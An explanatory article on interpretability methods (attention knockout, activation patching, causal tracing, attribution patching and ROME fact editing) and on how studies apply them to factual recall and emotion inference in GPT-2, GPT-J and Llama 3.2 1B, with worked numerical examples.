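# Tracing how language models recall facts and infer emotions: attention knockout, activation patching and information flow

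## What does a language model compute between a question and its answer?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model that has learned the fact ranks "Apple" first. Given "A housemate came at me with a knife" and a request to name the emotion, a model that handles the task ranks "fear" above "joy" or "boredom". Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain such answers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. One strand of the field traces information flow to find which words of the input an answer depends on, how deep in the network their contribution arrives, and which components carry it.

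The prompt doesn't contain the word "Apple", so the answer has to come from the numerical parameters the model learned in training. The sentence about the housemate doesn't contain an emotion word either. The network produces both answers at the last position in the text, which at first represents only a short word or punctuation mark. Anything the model computes about Beats Music, or about the housemate and the knife, has to reach that position from earlier ones.

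### Tokens, layers and a running sum

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rare name several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which is also the source of the Beats Music prompt, gives the example of "Pietro Mennea", which becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". A token's position is its place in the input. If each word of the Beats Music prompt is one token, the prompt has five positions, and the model predicts the answer at the last one, which holds "by".

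The model looks up each token in a table and retrieves a vector, its embedding. This is the position's first hidden state. In the largest version of GPT-2 a hidden state consists of 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta on which much of the emotion research relies, has 2,048 numbers per hidden state and 16 layers. Every layer contains an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network), and each of the two adds its output to what is already there:

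$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention output and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the MLP output. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most accounts drop for simplicity. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, and all layers communicate by reading from it and adding to it. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

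After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state at the last position by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. For example, if the vocabulary had three tokens with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

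Since the hidden state is a sum and the readout is linear apart from rescaling, a researcher can split the logit for "Apple" into one contribution from the embedding and one from each sublayer at the last position. This split counts only direct contributions. An MLP sublayer at "Music" adds nothing to the sum at "by", so it can affect the answer only through attention.

### Why blocking attention is informative

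An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama 3.2 1B. To update position $r$, a head computes a query vector from the hidden state at $r$, and a key vector and a value vector from the hidden state at every position $c$. The dot product of query and key measures how relevant $c$ is to $r$, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one:

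$$A_{rc} = \mathrm{softmax}_c\left(\frac{q_r \cdot k_c}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M_{rc}\right)$$

The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the hidden state at $r$. The mask $M_{rc}$ is zero when $c$ is at or before $r$. When $c$ comes after $r$, the mask is minus infinity, which makes the weight exactly zero, so no position can read from later text. Each weight $A_{rc}$ is an attention edge, a connection through which $r$ reads from $c$ in one head of one layer. Elhage and colleagues stress that one part of the head, the queries and keys, determines where it reads from, while a separate part, the value and output matrices, determines what it moves.

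The MLP sublayer has a simpler form:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F\,\sigma\left(W_I\,(x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell})\right)$$

where $W_I$ and $W_F$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Only the index $i$ occurs on the right-hand side, so an MLP changes a position using nothing but that position's own vector. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that Geva and colleagues also studied, the two sublayers run side by side and the MLP does not see the attention output of its own layer, but it is just as local.

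*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised example of how the two sublayers process "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP sublayers there combine the two names into a representation of the basketball player, which triggers associations stored in the MLP weights, such as the sport and the team. Another head carries the result to "plays", where the model predicts "basketball". In practice, the sublayers' roles are less distinct. A head's value and output matrices transform the information they move, and Beckmann notes that they can also store facts.

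An MLP cannot fetch information from another position. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which can only predict the next token from the current one. Its best predictions reproduce how often one token follows another. At "by", nothing in such a model would favor Apple over any other owner, author or deadline.

In the Beats Music prompt, "Music" is the only subject position that can attend to the whole name. The mask prevents it from attending to "is owned by", which comes later, so the hidden states at "Beats" and "Music" are identical whether the rest of the prompt is about the company's owner or the year it was founded. The state at "Music" may contain a lot of information about the company, possibly including that Apple owns it, but it can't indicate that the owner is the fact to report. The model can only combine the subject and relation at later positions.

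Attention is a good place to intervene because information about Beats Music can reach the last position only through attention edges. If blocking some of these edges lowers the probability of "Apple", they carried information that the prediction depended on. But even if blocking the direct edges from the subject to the last position doesn't change the answer, the answer may still depend on the subject. Information may have moved from "Music" to "owned" in an early layer, and then from "owned" to "by".

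### The two tasks

In the factual task, each fact consists of a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an attribute (Apple). The prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model has to predict the attribute as the next token. Geva and colleagues treat all tokens outside the subject as expressing the relation. They drew their prompts from CounterFact, an existing collection of factual statements, and kept only those that each model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. They looked at a single token of the answer, so "Wash" can stand in for "Washington".

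The emotion task comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025). It uses crowd-enVENT, a dataset of 6,800 short descriptions in which crowdworkers recall events that made them feel a particular emotion. The 13 labels include joy, pride, relief, guilt, shame, fear and a neutral option. The main prompt consists of a request for the inferred emotion, two solved examples (the birth of a first child for joy, the death of a dog for sadness), the event and the word "Answer:". Tak and colleagues then compare the logits of only the 13 labels.

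When Llama 3.2 1B was free to use any word, its choice rarely matched the writer's label. When the choice was restricted to 13 emotion words, all the models Tak and colleagues tested reached an accuracy of roughly 40% or more, compared with around 7% for chance and about 50% for human readers. Human readers score only about 50% because the label records what the writer felt, which a reader often cannot tell. For example, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labelled as pride, although joy would also be a reasonable answer. Like Geva and colleagues, Tak and colleagues analysed only the cases that the model got right, at least 2,700 per model. Both sets of results therefore describe how models reach correct answers, and the emotion results describe how models rank 13 words.

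Emotion inference in this sense means reading about events that happened to other people, and a correct label does not by itself imply that the model feels anything. Even *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic that describes reading words such as "panic" from a model's internal states, takes no position on how such states relate to subjective experience.

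### Reading a hidden state

Probing is one of two common ways to find out what a hidden state contains without changing the model's computation. A probe is a small classifier. To build one, researchers run many labelled texts through the model, save each text's vector at a chosen layer and position, and train the classifier to predict the label from the vector. They then test it on new texts. Tak and colleagues did this for the 13 emotions at the last position. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes' accuracy rose until about layer 10 of 16 and then levelled off.

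A probe's poor score is hard to interpret. The probes were linear, meaning that each label's score was a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. Adding one hidden layer to the probe considerably raised accuracy in the model's early layers, so some of the information was evidently there before a linear probe could detect it. Flexible probes have the opposite weakness, because a powerful enough classifier may compute the emotion from other information in the vector, even if the model has not.

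Vocabulary projection needs no training. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced its best-known form, the logit lens, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's final readout to a hidden state from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to subjects. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the state at the last token of "Iron Man" yields "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark", among others. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, layer 22 of GPT-J yields "music", "piano" and "composition".

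The logit lens works to the extent that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Additive updates encourage this but do not guarantee it. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, but the lens would then return nonsense. Coordinates do seem to shift between layers in practice. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while a lens with a learned correction for each layer does. Anthropic's more recent Jacobian lens corrects for the same drift by estimating how a small change to a hidden state would affect the model's later outputs, averaged over many texts. However, the forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that it performed worse than the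 plain logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium one.

Even where the coordinates match, the lens only shows a state as a prediction of the next word. In one of nostalgebraist's tests, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in a passage. It did so correctly, but the word reached the top of the readout only in the last layers. The model must have kept usable information about the word all along, in a form that the lens did not detect.

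### Readable information and used information

Even if a probe finds the emotion, or the lens shows "Apple", the model's answer may not depend on that information. A probe can use every number in the vector and learns whatever weighting best predicts its label. Later sublayers read the same vector through their own fixed matrices, which may give that information little or no weight. The residual stream also keeps anything that no sublayer cancels, so it can hold leftovers from earlier steps and by-products that no later component needs.

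*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment restricted to trials on which a model had picked the wrong one of about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer, the same state from which the model produced its wrong answer, still identified the correct candidate with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the chance rate.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can read and what affects the prediction, using image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the positions showing the objects, but swapping in states from another image at those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, the same swap flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count. Because these are vision models, the results don't show which layers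 matter in Llama or GPT-2, but the architecture is similar enough that we shouldn't assume probing and swapping will agree in language models either.

The gap between reading information from a language model and using it to control the output varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether directions that encode a parent category can also control the words a model predicts. Two Llama models scored relatively well on both reading and control. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, the category was often reasonably easy to read, but the directions had only weak control over the output.

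In the emotion study, probes could still read the emotion from the attention outputs in late layers of Llama 3.2 1B, but accuracy barely changed when Tak and colleagues deleted those outputs. This is probably because the last position mostly attends to itself by then, so the late heads pass on a signal that its hidden state already contains. Probing alone can't show whether an attention output adds the signal or only copies it.

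Removing information from a model and checking whether its answer changes is a different kind of test from reading its hidden states. In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the property a probe had identified from the hidden states, then measured the model's behaviour. According to the summary in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the property. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field's methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accordingly rate the causal evidence from probing as weak and the evidence from vocabulary projection as only correlational. They rate the evidence from interventions as strong, but warn that interventions require more computation and can introduce artefacts. To learn whether "by" gets its answer from "Music", or whether a mid-layer attention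 output determines the choice of "fear", researchers have to block the connection or swap the state and see whether the answer changes.

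## How do researchers block a connection or swap a hidden state?

In an intervention, researchers run the same model at least twice. In one run, the model processes a prompt normally and the researchers record its answer. In another, code overwrites chosen numbers inside the network as the model computes them, and later steps use the altered values. The model's parameters stay the same. If the answer changes, it depended on the replaced numbers.

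### Attention knockout

Geva and colleagues devised attention knockout to find out which positions the last position reads from, and in which layers. For "Beats Music is owned by", the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record $p$, the probability of "Apple".
2. Choose the position $r$ that does the reading (here "by") and the positions $c$ to block (here "Beats" and "Music").
3. Choose a window of consecutive layers.
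4. Run the model again. In every head $j$ of every layer $\ell$ in the window, set $M_{rc}^{\ell,j} = -\infty$ before the softmax.
5. Record the new probability $p'$ and compute the relative change, $(p' - p)/p$.
6. Shift the window by one layer and repeat.

The blocked position $c$ must be at or before $r$, because the model's own mask already hides everything after $r$. (Geva and colleagues print this condition the wrong way round, as $r \leq c$.) If $c = r$, the last position can't read from itself.

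The blocked edge then has a weight of zero, just as edges to later text do. The hidden state at "Music" stays intact, so "owned" can still read from it and may pass that information on to "by". The knockout removes only what "by" would have read directly from "Music" in those layers. Anything that reached "by" in an earlier layer is still there.

### A worked example

Suppose one attention head at the last position attends to four places: the first token, the subject, the relation and the last position itself. Each place's contribution to the answer's logit is its attention weight times the amount it would add if it received all of the head's attention. The only rival answer has a logit of 0.

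| Position read | Contribution per unit of weight | Weight in the normal run | Weight with the subject blocked | Weight with the subject zeroed after the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0 | 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.5 |
| Subject | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation | 1 | 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| Last position | 0 | 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| **Answer's logit** | | **1.3** | **0.143** | **0.1** |
| **Answer's probability** | | **0.786** | **0.536** | **0.525** |

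In the normal run, the logit is 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3. When the mask blocks the subject, the softmax divides each remaining weight by 0.7 so that the weights still sum to one. The relation's weight grows from 0.1 to 0.143, and so does its contribution. Zeroing the subject's weight after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, and the head's total attention drops to 0.7. Geva and colleagues mention a related method by Mohebbi and colleagues that zeroes value vectors, and they regard its blocking effect as the same. It cuts off the same information, but it produces the numbers in the last column of the table rather than those in the column before it.

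Because the remaining weights are rescaled, blocking the first token in this example would raise the subject's weight from 0.3 to 0.6 and double the answer's logit from 1.3 to 2.6, even though the first token contributes nothing. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, however, blocking the first position usually lowered the answer's probability substantially, whichever token was there. Geva and colleagues therefore repeated their main experiment without blocking the first position.

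The size of the effect depends on how we measure it. Blocking the subject lowers the logit by 89% but the probability by only 32%, from 0.786 to 0.536. The answer still scores higher than its rival, so counting correct answers would show no effect. If the rest of the model added 5 to the answer's logit, the same knockout would still remove 1.157 from it, but the probability would fall only from 0.998 to 0.994.

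### Sublayer knockout

Sublayer knockout removes everything that an attention or MLP sublayer would have added at one position. To find out which sublayers build up information about the subject, Geva and colleagues set $a_i^{\ell}$ or $m_i^{\ell}$ to zero at the subject's last token, in ten consecutive layers at a time. Tak and colleagues did this at the last position of the emotion prompts, and also tried replacing the output $x$ with random noise of the same length:

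$$x \leftarrow \frac{\|x\|}{\|r\|}\, r, \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $r$ is a vector of independent random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In Llama 3.2 1B, $r$ has 2,048 entries and a length of about 45, regardless of the length of the output it replaces. The fraction rescales $r$ to that output's length, so only the direction is random.

Researchers choose zeros or noise largely out of habit. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that researchers have not agreed on what should replace a deleted value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, write that zero has no special meaning for an activation (any intermediate vector the model computes). They consider it slightly more principled to replace an activation with its average over a dataset, which removes what is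 specific to the prompt and keeps what all prompts share.

The emotion study's knockouts are coarser than attention knockout because the attention output at the last position mixes contributions from every position in the prompt, including the two solved examples and the last position itself. If deleting this output changes the answer from "fear" to something else, the answer depended on it, but the deletion doesn't show which words the information came from. In the worked example, a sublayer knockout would remove the relation's 0.1 along with the subject's 1.2.

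Tak and colleagues also replaced whole hidden states, which is even more drastic because it also removes what earlier layers have added. As they expected, this had a large effect in every layer.

### Activation patching

Patching inserts a value from another run of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the basic procedure:

1. Choose two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Louvre is in" (Paris) and "The Colosseum is in" (Rome).
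2. Run the model on the source prompt, here the one about the Louvre, and save the activations of interest.
3. Run it on the destination prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position.
4. Measure how the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" have changed.
5. Repeat for other layers, positions or components.

The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Swapping hidden states between prompts about the Louvre and the Colosseum finds components that handle the landmark. Swapping between "The Colosseum is in" and the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds components that respond to the language. To find where the model determines which attribute to report, a researcher could compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of". The experiment can't detect components that respond only to what the two prompts share.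 For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can't identify a component that responds to political leaders in general, because its output is the same in both runs.

Tak and colleagues paired event descriptions with different emotion labels and swapped activations at the last position. They counted a swap as successful if the model gave the source text's emotion for the destination text. In a closer test of Llama 3.2 1B with 200 pairs, they also counted how often the label changed to a third emotion. Since every prompt ends with "Answer:", the swapped positions match even when the descriptions differ in length. But the descriptions differ in more than emotion, unlike minimal pairs such as the Louvre and the Colosseum. A story about a housemate with a knife also differs from one about a strawberry cobbler in topic and wording, and the copied vector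 may carry any of these differences.

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the altered value. Path patching is more selective and lets only one chosen component receive that value. This helps researchers tell whether one component influences the output directly or only through another.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching that needs only one prompt. It consists of three runs:

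1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researcher saves all its hidden states.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model has trouble identifying the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. **Restored run.** The model again starts from the noisy embeddings, but at one position and layer the code puts back the clean hidden state. All later computation continues from there.

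Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect of a hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ is the amount recovered by restoring it:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\mathrm{IE}(h_i^{\ell}) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{\ell}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Meng and colleagues averaged their results across 1,000 prompts that the largest GPT-2 completed correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring ten consecutive MLP outputs at the subject's last token raised the probability to at most 15.0%, an indirect effect of 6.6 points, or a little over a third of the total.

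The noise has to be strong for this to work. Meng and colleagues set its standard deviation to three times that of the token embeddings. When they set it equal to that of the embeddings, the total effect was very small, so there was hardly any damage to repair.

According to Geva and colleagues, causal tracing tests where information is located, while attention knockout tests where it propagates. A clean state restored at "Needle" can influence the answer through any later layer, and the indirect effect measures the combined influence of all these routes. A knockout tests one route at a time but doesn't show what information passes through it.

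### Windows of several layers

Most of these experiments intervene in several neighbouring layers at once.

| Experiment | What it changes | Window | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues, attention knockout | Edges into the last position | 9 of 48 layers in GPT-2, 5 of 28 in GPT-J | Relative change in the answer's probability |
| Meng and colleagues, causal tracing in GPT-2 | Hidden states or sublayer outputs, at any position | 1 layer for hidden states, 10 of 48 for sublayer outputs | Probability recovered |
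| Tak and colleagues, sublayer knockout in Llama 3.2 1B | Sublayer outputs at the last position | 1 to 5 of 16 layers | Accuracy |
| Tak and colleagues, activation patching | Sublayer outputs or hidden states at the last position | Usually 5 layers in every model | How often the source's emotion appears |

Geva and colleagues block attention across a window of layers because a knockout in layer 20 alone might come too late: attention in layer 19 might already have copied the relevant information to "by". Meng and colleagues use windows because restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect. Restoring a single hidden state did have an effect, but a hidden state contains a running sum, and a sublayer's output is only one term of it.

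Wider windows produce larger effects but locate them less precisely. When Geva and colleagues blocked the relation in one layer of GPT-2 at a time, the probability didn't noticeably change. It dropped clearly only with wider windows. Tak and colleagues found that emotions were harder to transfer in larger models unless the patch spanned more layers, and they chose a five-layer patch for every model. Five layers are almost a third of Llama 3.2 1B, whereas the nine layers Geva and colleagues used are less than a fifth of GPT-2.

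Restoring a window of neighbouring layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each layer alone. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two for MLP outputs in GPT-2. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the peak from the summed single-layer effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that several layers may jointly do something that none does alone, or that a continuous block of clean outputs may prevent corrupted information from entering in between. A peak at layer 17 in a windowed plot therefore reflects the effect of the whole window centred on that layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

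### Sufficient or necessary?

Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run and "noising" for damaging an activation in a clean run. They stress that the two methods answer different questions. Denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring back the correct answer, while noising tests whether it is necessary for that answer.

They illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. C needs correct input from both in the AND case, but from only one in the OR case.

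| | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Damage only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| **C needs A and B** | The answer stays wrong, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| **C needs A or B** | The answer recovers | The answer stays right, because B still works |

Restoring one component at a time would miss both A and B in the AND case, and damaging one at a time would miss both in the OR case. Both arrangements occur in real models. One attention head may depend on the output of an earlier head (AND), or two heads may do the same job (OR).

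Even a successful restoration reveals little about earlier steps in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and then an MLP neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because the neuron computed it from clean inputs. Restoring only the head or only the embedding of "Peace" isn't enough, so denoising finds only the last step. Noising finds the whole chain, because damaging any part of it breaks the prediction.

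Both kinds of result hold only for the prompts in the experiment. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, therefore describes a successful patch as sufficient in the context of the destination prompt. The emotion swaps test sufficiency in this sense, while attention knockout and sublayer knockout test necessity. If a knockout has no effect, the blocked edges or deleted outputs may still carry the answer in normal use, since a relay or a backup component could take over when they are missing.

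### How the measure and the corruption affect the result

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the conclusions of patching experiments depend on two choices that earlier studies had made in different ways. One is how to corrupt the prompt. Researchers can add noise to the subject, as Meng and colleagues did, or replace it with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The other is whether to measure the probability of the correct answer or the logit difference, meaning the correct answer's logit minus that of the wrong answer. They rescale the logit difference so that 0 corresponds to the corrupted run and 1 to the clean run:

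$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

They restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was much less visible with replaced subjects. The peak with noise was two to five times as high, depending on the window. They do not conclude that noise always exaggerates the peak, since replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

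The choice of measure also changed which position seemed to matter most. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP outputs across all layers and divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When researchers replace the subject and measure probability, the last token has more than four times the effect of the middle ones. When they add noise instead and measure logit difference, the last token has less effect than the middle ones. The model and the facts are the same in all four combinations of method and measure.

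Zhang and Nanda advise against using probability to measure the effect of patching, partly because it can hide components that work against the correct answer. They show this with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". Two of the model's attention heads lower the logit of the correct name. When they corrupted the sentences by exchanging the names, the probability of the correct name fell to 0.03 on average. Probability can't go below zero, so patching in a harmful head can lower it by at most another 0.03, and one of the two heads didn't stand out. Logit difference can go below zero, and they identified both heads with it.

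For the corruption, they recommend replacing tokens where possible, because they suspect that noise creates states unlike any the model encounters in ordinary text.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that logit difference can also mislead. The model usually favours the wrong answer in the corrupted run, so a patch that merely disrupts the model will lower that answer's logit and improve the difference as if it had restored the right answer. They suggest checking the two logits separately and comparing several measures. They are most sceptical of measures that only record whether the answer changed. With these, researchers can credit the one component that pushes the answer over a threshold and miss others that contribute just as much.

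Geva and colleagues measured probabilities, while Tak and colleagues counted correct labels and successful transfers, so weak contributions are easier to miss in the emotion results. For example, a knockout that halved the lead of "fear" over "anger" in every text would not change accuracy on the emotion task. Averaging over thousands of texts helps, because some have a narrow lead that a small disturbance can overturn, but it does not remove the problem.

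### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching requires a separate run for each component and position. Llama 3.2 1B has 512 attention heads, so testing each of them at 50 positions would take 25,600 runs for one pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. Let $M$ be the measure of interest, $a$ an activation and $\delta$ the change that the patch would make to it. Then

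$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ measures how strongly $M$ responds to tiny changes in $a$, and one backward pass computes it for every activation. Neel Nanda's 2023 post *Attribution Patching Activation Patching at Industrial Scale* recommends the technique for exploration and for narrowing down hypotheses, but does not claim that it is perfectly reliable.

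The estimate assumes that the probability keeps changing at the same rate as it does for a tiny change. In the worked example, blocking the subject lowers the logit by 1.157. At the starting logit of 1.3, the probability changes by 0.168 per unit of logit, so the estimated drop in probability is 0.195, while the true drop is 0.250. The head's output enters the logit linearly, so all of the error comes from the softmax that follows.

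Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, reach a similar diagnosis for real models. Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and the curvature of the patched component itself hardly predicts it. They add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. Computing its product with $\delta$ takes one additional backward pass and doesn't require the full matrix. In the worked example, the correction changes the estimated drop from 0.195 to 0.259, much closer to 0.250. Dividing the correction's size by the original estimate gives a reliability score. Here the score is 0.33, just above the 0.3 at which Zhang and Wang would flag an estimate as suspect.

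Gradient estimates can also fail when an attention head gives a position almost no weight. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score before the softmax has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.01, that change is 4.6 and would raise the weight to about 0.50, but the gradient at the starting point predicts only 0.06. Edin and colleagues regard this kind of saturation as a major reason gradient methods fail in language models. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), their remedy includes softening the softmax in the backward pass by dividing all scores by two. Zhang and Wang found that the method estimated the effects of individual components less accurately than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons, although they note that Edin and colleagues designed it for a different goal.

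Zhang and Wang compared methods by their average error on the five components with the largest true effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2, attribution patching had an error of 18.1%. A single correction reduced the error to 12.0%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps, each with its own correction, reduced it to 3.0%. The uncorrected method ranked one head 27th, while actual patching ranked it 7th. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

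The error was much larger for factual recall, at 53.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and 60.8% in Gemma 2 9B, and using five steps only reduced it to 48.7% and 56.9%. Zhang and Wang corrupted these prompts by replacing one token with a random one, a harsher change than replacing one landmark with another, so carefully matched prompts might give better estimates. With errors this large, the gradient can suggest which components to patch in a factual prompt, but it can't replace the patching.

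## Does causal tracing show where a fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find where GPT models store facts. A trace shows which hidden states can restore the answer "Seattle" after noise has obscured "Space Needle" in the prompt. But hidden states exist only while the model processes a prompt, while the facts persist in its weights. To connect the hidden states to the weights, they proposed that certain MLP sublayers look facts up, and tested this by rewriting facts in those sublayers' weights.

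### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, restoring a single clean hidden state had a strong average effect at two sites. The late site is the last position in the final layers, where an effect is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from there. Meng and colleagues present the early site, at the subject's last token in the middle layers, as a new discovery. The effect there peaked at 8.7 percentage points in layer 15, a little under half of the total effect.

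At the subject's last token, restoring ten layers of attention outputs recovered only 1.6 points, compared with 6.6 for MLP outputs. Restoring attention outputs had a larger effect at the prompt's last position, peaking at about 8 points around layer 32.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the effect at the early site depends on the MLPs. They restored a clean hidden state at the subject's last token but kept the MLP outputs at that position fixed at their corrupted values, so the MLPs couldn't respond to the clean state. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference. It therefore seems that the middle MLPs must process a clean state from a low layer, while a state from a higher layer already contains the result.

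Meng and colleagues concluded that mid-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output properties the model has memorised about it. These outputs add up over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well.

Some facts don't fit the average pattern. When the model names the developer of Windows Media Player, the decisive lookup happens at "Windows" rather than "Player". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, only "Mitsubishi" matters. The model seems to infer where Madame de Montesson died mainly from "Madame", which looks more like a guess based on the French title than a memory of her.

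### Rewriting a fact with ROME

If an MLP stores the fact, changing its weights in the right way should change the fact. Meng and colleagues built an editing method for this purpose, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It alters only $W_F$, the second matrix of one MLP sublayer, and treats it as a memory. The vector $k$ that enters the matrix is a key, and the output $W_F k$ is the value stored under that key. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

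1. **Find the key.** Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in the subject's name. Record the vector that enters $W_F$ at the subject's last token, and average these vectors to get $k_*$.
2. **Find the value.** Search for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the subject otherwise stays the same.
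3. **Change the matrix** so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$\hat{W}_F = W_F + \frac{(v_* - W_F k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which is what "rank one" means. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions are common among keys, and its purpose is to protect other memories. Under any other key $k$, the output shifts by the same vector $v_* - W_F k_*$, multiplied by

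$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Suppose keys have just two entries, $k_* = (1, 1)$, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the first direction is more common in ordinary text. The key $(1, 0)$ then receives 20% of the change, rather than the 50% it would receive without $C$. The share for the key $(0, 1)$ rises to 80%, but keys in that direction are less common.

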